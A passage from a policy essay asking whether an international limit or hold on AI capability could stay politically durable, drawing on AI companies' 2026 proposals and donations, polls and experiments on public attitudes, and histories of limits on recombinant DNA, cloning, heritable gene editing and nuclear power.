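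The restriction also narrowed, from a whole model to certain dangerous uses and the version with fewer safeguards. The company may have found a way to give people most of the benefit without most of the danger, or it may have been readier to judge its safeguards adequate once it had something to sell. It kept the less guarded version restricted for months longer, which favours the first explanation, though fear of lawsuits and of the US government would have had the same effect.

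### Asking for limits on everyone

As Anthropic gave up its strictest limit on itself, people in the industry began to ask for limits on all AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI labs, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case AIs began to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, 2026). A few days later, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

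Around the same time, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition to give the government the power to slow AI development. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in shares, so a slowdown could make many of the signers poorer. Their support is evidence that not everyone with a financial stake in AI will oppose a limit. But a petition is easy to sign, and a power that some future government might use is easier to support than a halt next month.

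Chief executives partly adopted the same position. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that companies had to increase AI's capabilities more slowly. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five principles for a law, including compulsory tests, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

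Ortutay reports that part of Amodei's proposal would block companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. This is very close to the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in February, except that it would apply to every company and the government would enforce it. Anthropic seems to still want the rule, but only if its competitors must follow it too, which is what one would expect if competition was the main reason it dropped the promise.

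Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He would stop building it if he came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but thinks Amodei simply asserts that careful work can make the risks small. If Amodei is wrong, slower progress would only postpone the danger.

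On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limit in steps and would have to show adequate safeguards before each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Like the limit in Plan A, this one would rise, but it would start above human level, beyond Kokotajlo's "sweet spot".

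OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. If it typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, roughly as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate.

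Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its products without changing its official score.

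Kaplan is probably right, and his objection shows how hard it would be to keep a limit at the agreed level. But a company also benefits from finding the proposed measure inadequate. He published the figures, which suggests that he wants a better measure, but until the companies agree on one, they can all support a limit without having to follow it.

AI companies may also need the government's permission to agree on a limit. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, might prevent a coordinated pause. A company therefore has good reason to ask for a law if it sincerely wants a shared limit, but also if it only wants to be seen asking and doesn't expect the law to pass.

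### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donations are a better guide than essays to what companies want from lawmakers, because donations cost money. In the 2026 American elections, AI companies and their investors spent on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, the month it dropped its promise, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safety rules.

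In these early figures, the side that wanted fewer rules had about five times as much money, which is roughly what Dickens would predict. But he expected the companies to be on one side, and they weren't. Anthropic's $20 million was only about two and a half hours of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, but it paid for a campaign against the wishes of some of the richest people in the industry.

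Brockman's part is the hardest to interpret. He helped fund a campaign against strict regulation and then, in November 2026, proposed limits on AI more capable than people. He may have changed his mind as AI improved, or he may want a few national rules for the most advanced models and dislike the many state laws that affect ordinary products. In the second case, we could learn little from his donations about how he would treat a hold. We also can't infer from the donations what voters wanted, since campaign groups often spend on whatever subject will win the seat.

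### Would a shared limit protect the leaders?

Karpf objects that Amodei runs the company that is winning the race and should not be the one to set its pace. This objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because a leading firm may honestly believe in a limit and also benefit from it.

A speed limit on AI progress lengthens the leading company's lead, while a ceiling on capability eliminates it. Suppose one company is six months ahead of the next. If governments make everyone progress at half speed, the second company needs a year to reach the leader's current level. If they instead fix a ceiling, the second company reaches it six months after the leader, and the two then sell much the same product and compete on price. Early caps and late holds are both ceilings, whereas Amodei asks for a speed limit and rejects a pause. His stated reasons may be the true ones, but a company that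 cared only about keeping its lead would ask for the same thing.

Safety rules could also protect the leaders from competition. If testing and outside evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its present rate, but half the revenue of a young company that earns $100 million. The young company might never reach the frontier. A law could avoid much of this by applying only to the largest developers, and whether the leaders support such an exemption would be a fair test of their motives.

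Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on China while the two countries cooperate on safety. This would protect both the American lead and his own company's. Plan A would do nearly the opposite, because its methods are published. Leading firms that support slower progress today could therefore come to strongly oppose Plan A.

Even so, a limit that made the leading firms' position more secure would have rich and well-organised defenders, much as fishing firms that own a share of the permitted catch can gain from the limit on it. This weakens Dickens's argument that a late hold would face united opposition from a very wealthy industry. An early cap would get less of this support, because a company with $895 billion of bills to pay has planned for AI that earns far more than today's. The firms might accept a late hold once they had reached its ceiling, provided they could keep newcomers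 out.

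## Public opinion as AI use spread

Voters choose the governments that would have to keep a limit on AI capability for ten years or more, though most voters, unlike companies, can't estimate what the limit would cost them. About half of American adults have started using chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so there is now some evidence of how voters react when AI becomes useful to them. They might want more capable AI, want a limit that protects what they already have, or use chatbots without changing their minds about how capable AI should be allowed to become.

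### More use and no less worry

The Pew Research Center, an independent American polling organisation, has asked people every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Since 2023 it has also asked whether they use ChatGPT.

| Year | Use ChatGPT | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
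|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 23% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 34% | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 52% | 9% |

The figures on concern come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), whose latest survey covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. The figures on use come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults. Pew changed the wording of the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last rise is less certain than the others.

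ChatGPT use more than doubled in three years, while concern about AI did not change. Concern had risen sharply earlier, from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, when most people had not yet tried ChatGPT. On average, using AI seems to have made the public neither more nor less concerned.

From 2023 to 2026, concern about AI rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64, a shift that the average does not show. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so concern rose most in an age group that uses AI a lot. This counts against the view that people become less concerned about AI as they use it, but the rise may also reflect worry about jobs. Young adults have the most working years ahead of them, and the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in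 two years.

People's worries about AI do not stem from finding it useless. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30 per cent of all adults think chatbots help their productivity and only 5 per cent think they hurt it. Since 49 per cent of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users feel more productive. Only about one user in six says that chatbots help their happiness.

In the same survey, 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 per cent said too slowly, and 19 per cent said the pace was about right. Even if every non-user chose "too quickly", about a quarter of users must have chosen it too. If everyone who chose "too slowly" was a user, they would still make up only 4 per cent of users. So three years of useful products have created almost no public demand for faster progress.

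These people were judging AI that was improving very fast, though, and someone who thinks progress is too fast doesn't necessarily want it to stop. In the fifth year of a hold, AI would not be advancing at all, and the 2 per cent might have grown a great deal.

### Polls about limits, and who paid for them

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which about 60 per cent supported the call. A 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But six months is short, and fewer than one adult in five had used ChatGPT, so most supporters had little to give up. The first poll shows that a pause could be popular at the start, but it is little evidence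 of how popular one would be in its tenth year.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that registered voters preferred safety rules even if the rules slowed development or made the United States lose its lead. The survey covered 1,741 voters in February 2026. Change Research works mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, but its other figures are close to Pew's, which suggests that its sample was not unusually hostile to AI companies. Seventy per cent of voters expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43 per cent expected the change to be negative and 25 per cent positive, or 30 and 18 per cent of all voters. Pew asked about the next 20 years and got 31 and 23 per cent.

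Polls with different sponsors also found that most respondents expected or worried about job losses from AI. Pew found that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a survey of just over 2,500 working-class voters for the campaign group Working Families Power, 73 per cent were worried about job losses, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. The polling firm Verasight found that 78 per cent were concerned about job losses, and that this concern varied less across groups than anything else in its survey.

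Poll answers seem to depend more on how a question is worded than on who paid for it. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 per cent of voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Someone who cares only about jobs, or only about fake videos, could say yes without endorsing a limit on capability. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that answers vary with the framing of the survey, and that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact. But when Pew asked about society over the next 20 years, 40 per cent expected harm and 16 per cent expected good.

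A limit also needs someone to enforce it, and 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence that their government can regulate AI effectively. This distrust depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, it rose by 20 points to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. If support for a limit followed the same pattern, each change of president would bring it new supporters and opponents, regardless of what AI had done for people.

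### What happens when people try AI

People who use AI more tend to oppose restrictions on it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that members of the public who used generative AI more often were more opposed to banning AI that has experiences of its own. That is an unusual kind of AI to ask about, and the result is only a correlation, which may arise because people who like AI use it more. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, and about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

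Cause and effect are just as hard to separate among people who feel threatened by AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) warns that people who are already politically alienated or pessimistic may see more danger to their jobs from AI, so AI may not have caused their alienation.

An experiment avoids this problem by deciding at random who uses AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one conducted in Britain in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. All participants had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge two opposing arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 to work without it, then asked both groups about AI and politics.

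People encouraged to use ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI seriously threatens humanity or that "the government should limit the use of some forms of AI". Their fear of losing their own jobs did not change, but they became more supportive of government help for workers, especially training, perhaps because they expected to do well themselves and worried about others.

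This is the best evidence that useful AI weakens support for limits. The experiment measured the effect minutes after the tasks, so it might not last. Limiting some uses of AI is also different from stopping its improvement. Even if the effect lasted, it would be small nationally. The share of Americans using ChatGPT rose by 26 points between 2023 and 2026. If each new user became 8.5 points less likely to support a limit, national support would fall by about 2 points. A poll of a few thousand people could easily miss that, and a modest rise in fear about jobs would cancel it. The experiment is therefore compatible with the flat trend Pew found.

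### What happens when people hear about job losses

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested messages about the economy on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three invented political statements or none. One statement promised higher productivity and new jobs from AI and automation, one warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and one gave both sides.

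Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The warning about jobs raised this share by 6.7 points, more than twice the 2.6 points by which the promise of growth lowered it. The balanced statement, which described both benefits and dangers, raised it by 4 points. Results were similar in all three countries, but these did not include China, whose government would have to keep any deal.

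However, "intervention" covers much more than limits. The researchers offered nine policies, including education, tax credits for innovation and taxes on robots. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

Other experiments found that fear often does not change what people want from government. In one, summarised in National Affairs' *Real work*, 2,440 American adults either read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or read nothing. Taken together, the warnings made people more worried about unemployment but no more willing to limit automation, pay a basic income or fund retraining. An earlier date generally did not make people more worried than a later one. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) found that news about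 AI and jobs had only a modest average effect on support for regulation, but a strong effect among people who knew a lot about technology.

Perhaps a general warning is too abstract. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched a video of an AI doing the most common core task of their occupation. The video affected their support for restrictive policies, such as regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. By contrast, people in the British experiment used AI as a tool for their work and became less keen on limits.

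Both groups had seen what AI could do, but they may have differed in whether they expected to keep their jobs and benefit from AI. For now, many workers seem to expect both. Lall argues in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to improve their pay and prospects. In Western Europe, workers in exposed jobs tend to support redistribution less.

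That expectation is reasonable while AI needs a person to direct it. At near-human level, an employer could often do without the person, and people's ordinary experience of AI would be more like watching a video of it doing their job than getting its help with an email. The goodwill found in the British experiment might then reverse. So evidence from the past three years is probably more relevant to an early cap, under which AI would largely remain a tool, than to a late hold.

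### Signing, voting and fighting a data centre

A limit lasts longer if voters will punish a government that breaks it, which requires them to act on their opinions. Battiston and colleagues measured people's willingness to act by letting them sign a real petition about AI and automation on Change.org. About 43 per cent of the sample said they would sign one, but only around 3 per cent did. Of those who signed, just over half chose the balanced petition and 36 per cent, or about 120 of the 11,418 people in the sample, chose the one that called for protection from the technology.

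Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign anything. The researchers think this helps explain why politicians had said so little about AI, since raising the subject might not mobilise anyone. They also cite Borwein and colleagues (2024), who found that technological change did not win votes the way offshoring did for candidates who promised to protect workers.

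The fieldwork is two years old, and the companies' spending in the 2026 elections suggests that they now expect AI to decide some people's votes. But in June 2026, Working Families Power was still complaining to The New Republic that neither party was addressing voters' worries about jobs.

Local campaigns against data centres are better evidence of commitment, because they take time and sometimes money. Residents of many American towns have fought new data centres at planning meetings and in court, and have stopped some of them. Their motives are often local, such as noise and the demand for water. The New Republic reports that voters also fear data centres will raise their utility bills. Olson's point about small groups applies well to these campaigns.

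These campaigners, though, oppose data centres whether they train new models or only serve existing ones, since both kinds use electricity. Kokotajlo's version of Plan S allows new data centres, so it would give them nothing they had asked for, and Plan A would involve building far more. Davidson's ban on new data centres would suit them best, even though AI would keep getting more capable.

Companies could also buy off some of the opposition. Respondents to the Working Families Power poll broadly agreed that AI companies should pay for the infrastructure and energy they use. A town that got cheaper electricity from a data centre might start to defend it, whichever models ran there.

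### Why the benefits are hard to see

The hope behind a late hold is that people will see large benefits and decide that they have enough, but benefits reach people well after the AI that makes them possible. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates two delays that start when AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The "diffusion gap" ends when AI actually does half of those jobs, and the "superhuman gap" ends when AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields.

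| Alexander's estimates | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion gap | under 3 years | under 10 years | he gives no figure |
| Superhuman gap | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |

Alexander compares the adoption of AI with that of the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He expects AI to spread faster because it can do much of the installation and staff training itself. Regulation is the main reason it could take longer.

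His estimates assume no international pause and imply that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. A late hold that lasted long enough would reverse that order. By his figures, there is a 25 to 50 per cent chance that the spread would reach the halfway mark before a five-year hold ended. Some benefits would come sooner, but a government might well have to defend the limit for years before most people had seen much of what AI below it could do.

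Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI use could spread slowly even if AI improves quickly, because human and organisational change will determine how fast it spreads more than capability will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want institutions to reform so that the benefits arrive sooner.

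If they are right, voters should lose less from a hold than they might think. A smarter model would add more drugs to the same queue for trials, and a country that reformed its trials during the hold could gain more than one that raised the ceiling. That is a good argument for a limit at either level, and trial reform gives governments something popular to do while the limit is in force. But a patient waiting for a treatment can't easily tell whether the ceiling or the trial system is causing the delay, and a politician would find it simpler to blame the ceiling than to explain how hospitals recruit people for trials.

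Even benefits that do arrive may win few supporters. Suppose AI lets an accounting firm cut its price for a tax return from $300 to $240. A thousand customers save $60 each, or $60,000 in total, but most never learn why. If the firm then dismisses an employee, that person knows AI was the reason and is far more likely than the customers to write to a member of Congress. Plan A's dividend would partly solve this problem, because people would notice receiving a cheque.

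Some of the gains will also go to people voters already resent. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, predicts that a large share will go to the leading AI companies, their investors and the owners of key inputs. Voters outside the United States could see jobs lost in their own country while the profits go abroad.

### Job losses during a late hold

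People became worried about jobs before official records showed much damage. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a policy group sceptical of restricting AI, summarises several studies of AI's effects on work. Researchers at Yale found no meaningful link between an industry's exposure to AI and its layoffs up to August 2025. Danish government records showed essentially no effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. A large American survey from January 2026 found slightly higher wages in exposed occupations and no drop in job openings.

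AI has improved a lot since the data for these studies were collected, and some people have lost work. The Next Web (2026) counted more than 96,000 job cuts in the technology industry in the first half of the year, although that figure includes cuts made for any reason. In 2024, 64 per cent of Americans already expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, so fear of unemployment can create support for limits without mass unemployment. That support could weaken if mass unemployment didn't come, and an early cap would make it less likely to come.

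Under a late hold, jobs would be at much greater risk, but actual job losses would depend on more than the ceiling. The Government Office for Science describes two futures for 2030 in which AI matches most humans at most mental tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work, new roles appear and the economy booms. In the other, AI replaces people in most tasks, causing widespread displacement. A hold at that level could lead to either future, and public support for it would surely differ between them.

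Alexander measures diffusion by the share of knowledge-work jobs that AI does, so the same change that would bring the benefits of a late hold would also take people's jobs. After a longer wait, voters would see more of both. The job losses would probably affect opinion more at first, because people can see them and know what caused them, and because the warning in the three-country experiment had a stronger effect than the promise.

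The anger that Dickens hopes would create the will to pause might lead to other demands instead. Workers who see AI doing their jobs seem to turn to taxes on automation and rules about AI use, and the voters in the Working Families Power poll wanted retraining and benefits for laid-off workers. A government in the third year of a late hold might therefore hear few demands for a smarter model and many for keeping the existing ones out of offices and hospitals. If it gave in, companies would pay less for permits to run AI, so the dividend meant to win those voters over would shrink.

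## Genetic engineering, cloning and nuclear power

History can show how a limit on a technology fares over decades, which opinion polls can't. Raymond Arnold cited cloning and nuclear power, which many countries have held back, as evidence that Plan S was achievable. Comparing the two is one way to test whether usefulness weakens a limit, because a cloned baby would be useful to almost nobody, while a reactor can supply a city with electricity. Genetic engineering is also relevant because biologists stopped part of it in 1974, just before it became the basis of an industry.

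| Limit | How long it lasted | Who stood to gain from ending it | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pause and strict rules on recombinant DNA | Seven months for the pause; about two and a half years for the strictest rules | Biologists, new biotechnology firms, drug companies | Insulin from pigs and cattle; less restricted laboratory methods |
| Bans on cloning babies | Since the 1990s, and still in force | Very few people | IVF, donated eggs and sperm |
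| Limits on cloning embryos for research | Still in force in some countries, never adopted in others | Stem-cell researchers, patients hoping for cures | From 2007, stem cells made from adult cells |
| Bans on heritable genome editing | Since about 1990 in Germany, and still in force | Some couples with inherited diseases, a few start-ups | Embryo screening, donated eggs |
| German nuclear phase-out | Law passed in 2002, last reactors closed in 2023 | Power companies at first, later electricity users | Coal, gas, wind, solar, imports |
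| Illinois ban on new reactors | 1987 to 2026 | Data centres, power companies, builders | Existing reactors, coal, gas |

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. Bacteria that receive it copy it as they multiply. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned in 1971 to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist feared that the experiment might spread cancer, and Mertz dropped it.

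In July 1974 her supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for an American bioethics commission in 1997, reports no known violation of this voluntary pause. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, an overwhelming majority agreed that "the pause is over" and that work should go on with safeguards, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

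Scientists obeyed the pause, but it required little sacrifice. It lasted seven months, everyone expected a conference to review it, and scientists could still do plenty of other experiments. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps after an accident but would resent a permanent limit on their engines.

Scientists were already losing patience when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal rules in June 1976. Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the agreements made at Asilomar were losing their influence. The new rules were stricter than those agreements, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The NIH rules bound only federally funded scientists, though most companies chose to follow them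 too.

The strict rules on gene-splicing research did not last long. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the steps by which the NIH loosened them. A full revision took effect around the start of 1979, and two more rounds of changes followed in 1980. In July 1981 the NIH exempted research with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that scientists used in about 80 per cent of studies. Europe also loosened its rules at first. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a special building in Heidelberg, planned at a cost of around 5 million marks, for the most dangerous gene-splicing work. By November 1980, after Germany had relaxed its rules, nobody had asked to use the building's highest level of security.

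### Did evidence or money loosen the rules?

The technique became more valuable in the same years that it came to look safer, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to the NIH relaxing its rules. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, four months after both inventors had signed the call for a pause. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Genentech announced in December 1977 that bacteria had made a human hormone, and by September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin. The NIH began to relax its rules a few months later.

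Yi argues that the push for commercial rewards contributed to the relaxation. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) makes the stronger claim that the interests of governments, companies and scientists decided the outcome in the United States and Britain, although nobody had resolved the technical problems.

The dates count against the strongest version of this argument. The drug company Eli Lilly did not apply to sell its bacterial insulin until May 1982, according to a history published by the FDA, the American drug regulator. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) calls this insulin the technology's first commercial health care product. So when the NIH relaxed its main rules, no patient depended on such a product. Diabetics were using insulin from pigs and cattle, a by-product of the meat industry, although the same article mentions worries in the early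 1970s that it might run short. No company was earning money from such a product either, so if money loosened the rules, it was money that people expected to make later.

The evidence about risk had changed too. Within six months of issuing the rules, Fredrickson writes, the NIH saw that they needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who thought it very unlikely that the K-12 strain of bacteria could become able to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't remove, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work in a bacterium. The NIH made its broadest exemption for K-12, the strain that scientists knew best, as we would expect if evidence was the main reason the NIH relaxed its rules.

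One rule directly hindered production by limiting each culture to 10 litres unless the NIH made an exception. Critics complained that nobody had studied the risks of industrial production, but companies got exceptions anyway. Money probably mattered more in this case than in ordinary laboratory work.

Berg and Singer report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had by then done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. That doesn't prove the officials of 1978 had pure motives, but it means the evidence they relied on supported the right conclusion. I would interpret this differently if the germs had turned out to be dangerous.

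### Scientists against a law

Lobbying had a clearer effect on Congress, where members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research. Some would have stopped it completely until its risks had been assessed. Cook-Deegan writes that in the spring of 1977 people assumed there would be a law and argued about what it would contain. Scientists and their organisations then appealed to Congress, and Fredrickson saw legislators lose enthusiasm. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

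Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) describes a similar case in New York. The state legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after biologists lobbied furiously against it. One of them was Norton Zinder, who had signed the call for a pause three years earlier. In Washington, a quarrel between two committee chairmen helped defeat the main bill, and politicians came to accept that the industry might move to Japan if there were delays in America. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that one of these chairmen asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill.

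Zinder could consistently support a short pause run by scientists and still think that a law would be clumsy and hard to repeal. But his example is a warning that some of the AI executives and employees who now ask for limits may fight the actual bill when they see it.

The rules also changed who won the race to make insulin. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. The laboratory learned of the mistake on 4 February and destroyed the clones in March, but the public didn't hear about the breach until 30 September, when a reporter for *Science* broke the story. The carrier turned out to be safer than the permitted ones, so no harm came of it.

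The strictest rules covered natural genes from animals and people, so Boyer legally avoided them at Genentech by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. Yi suggests that without Asilomar someone else might have won the race to make insulin. An AI company facing a limit on compute would get around it in a similar way, by turning to better algorithms.

The rules on gene technology did not loosen everywhere, because political opposition can keep a technology restricted even after it becomes useful and demonstrably safer. Denmark passed a very strict law on gene technology in 1986, and West Germany passed a rather stringent one in 1990. Bacterial insulin was on sale by then, and in 1986 a group of government experts from rich countries had found no scientific basis for special laws.

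### Cloning for babies and cloning for cures

Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Cook-Deegan could think of no compelling reason to do so, and suggested that a moratorium might serve mainly to stop "an egocentric billionaire". Infertile couples could already use IVF or donated eggs and sperm. Almost nobody lost anything because of the bans, so they have needed very little defending.

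Unlike cloning babies, cloning for research promised to be useful. Scientists hoped to make an embryo with a patient's own DNA, take stem cells from it and grow tissue that the patient's body would not reject. When France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against cloning babies in 2001, almost every government agreed with the aim. But the United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted the treaty to forbid research cloning too, while Britain, China and others refused to give it up. This disagreement prevented a binding treaty against cloning babies, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

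The promise of cures using cells from cloned embryos split governments before any patient had been cured this way. It also swayed voters in California, who in 2004 approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, including work that the federal government would not fund.

In 2007 scientists turned human skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. This gave researchers a substitute for cloning embryos, and most of them lost interest in cloning. Countries that had banned research cloning could then keep their bans without giving up much. If the skin-cell method had failed and cloning had produced a cure for diabetes, I doubt that all those bans would have lasted.

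Moral belief could also explain why some limits last. Congress and successive administrations refused to fund IVF research and riskier research on fetuses for most of the 23 years before Cook-Deegan wrote, although doctors expected benefits. He contrasts this with recombinant DNA, where people worried about infection and experiments could reduce that worry. No experiment can settle the moral status of an embryo. On this account, a limit on AI would last longer if people thought it wrong to build machines that surpass us than if they only feared an accident. But the American restriction applied only to public money. Private clinics continued to provide IVF, and the restriction might not have lasted if it had closed them.

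### Babies with edited genes

Most countries that have considered the question also forbid doctors to make genetic changes that a child would pass on. In 1997 this was a crime in Germany, Britain's licensing authority could not approve it, and an American committee declined to consider proposals "at present". Cook-Deegan noticed that these rules fitted one case badly. Mitochondria, the small structures that power our cells, carry a few genes of their own, and a mother with faulty ones can pass on a serious disease. Doctors could move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter would then pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the procedure breaks most bans on heritable changes, although it was not what legislators were worried about.

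Britain legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children. Britain first relaxed its limit where the benefit was clear and the alternative was poor, since a woman who used a donor's whole egg would have a child who wasn't genetically hers. It still forbids other heritable editing. An AI agreement might weaken in the same way, through a series of sympathetic exceptions, and a more capable model for medical research would be an obvious candidate.

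CRISPR, a cheap and precise way to edit genes, made the wider ban much more important after 2012. Scientists again called for restraint and then held a conference, which *Trust in Science* compares with what happened in the 1970s. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering applications for such work.

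Commercial pressure to edit human embryos is small so far. In 2025 a few American start-ups began to explore embryo editing, and one, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Anthropic's spending commitments are about 30,000 times as large. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one, so few have a medical need for editing. Parents who want taller or cleverer children would be a larger market, but editing for those traits would be much harder to defend in public.

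Professional and industry bodies for gene therapy responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Their members treat patients by making edits that are not inherited, and a scandal about edited babies could damage that business. Supporters of a late hold rely on people who profit from a permitted technology to defend the limit on a reckless next step, and this is the best example of that in these three histories. It works partly because gene therapists would earn little from edited babies, whereas AI companies expect to earn a great deal from the next model.

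### Nuclear power, which was useful and still restricted

Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. A 2002 law had banned new reactors and limited the lives of the old ones. This phase-out lasted eight years, until a new government with different views extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan a few months later, fear led the same government to close eight reactors and set a final date of 2022 for the rest.

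Germany's nuclear phase-out faced its hardest test in 2022, when Russia cut off gas supplies and energy prices soared. The government let the last three reactors run three and a half months longer than planned, then closed them in April 2023, although polls that month found that most Germans opposed the closure.

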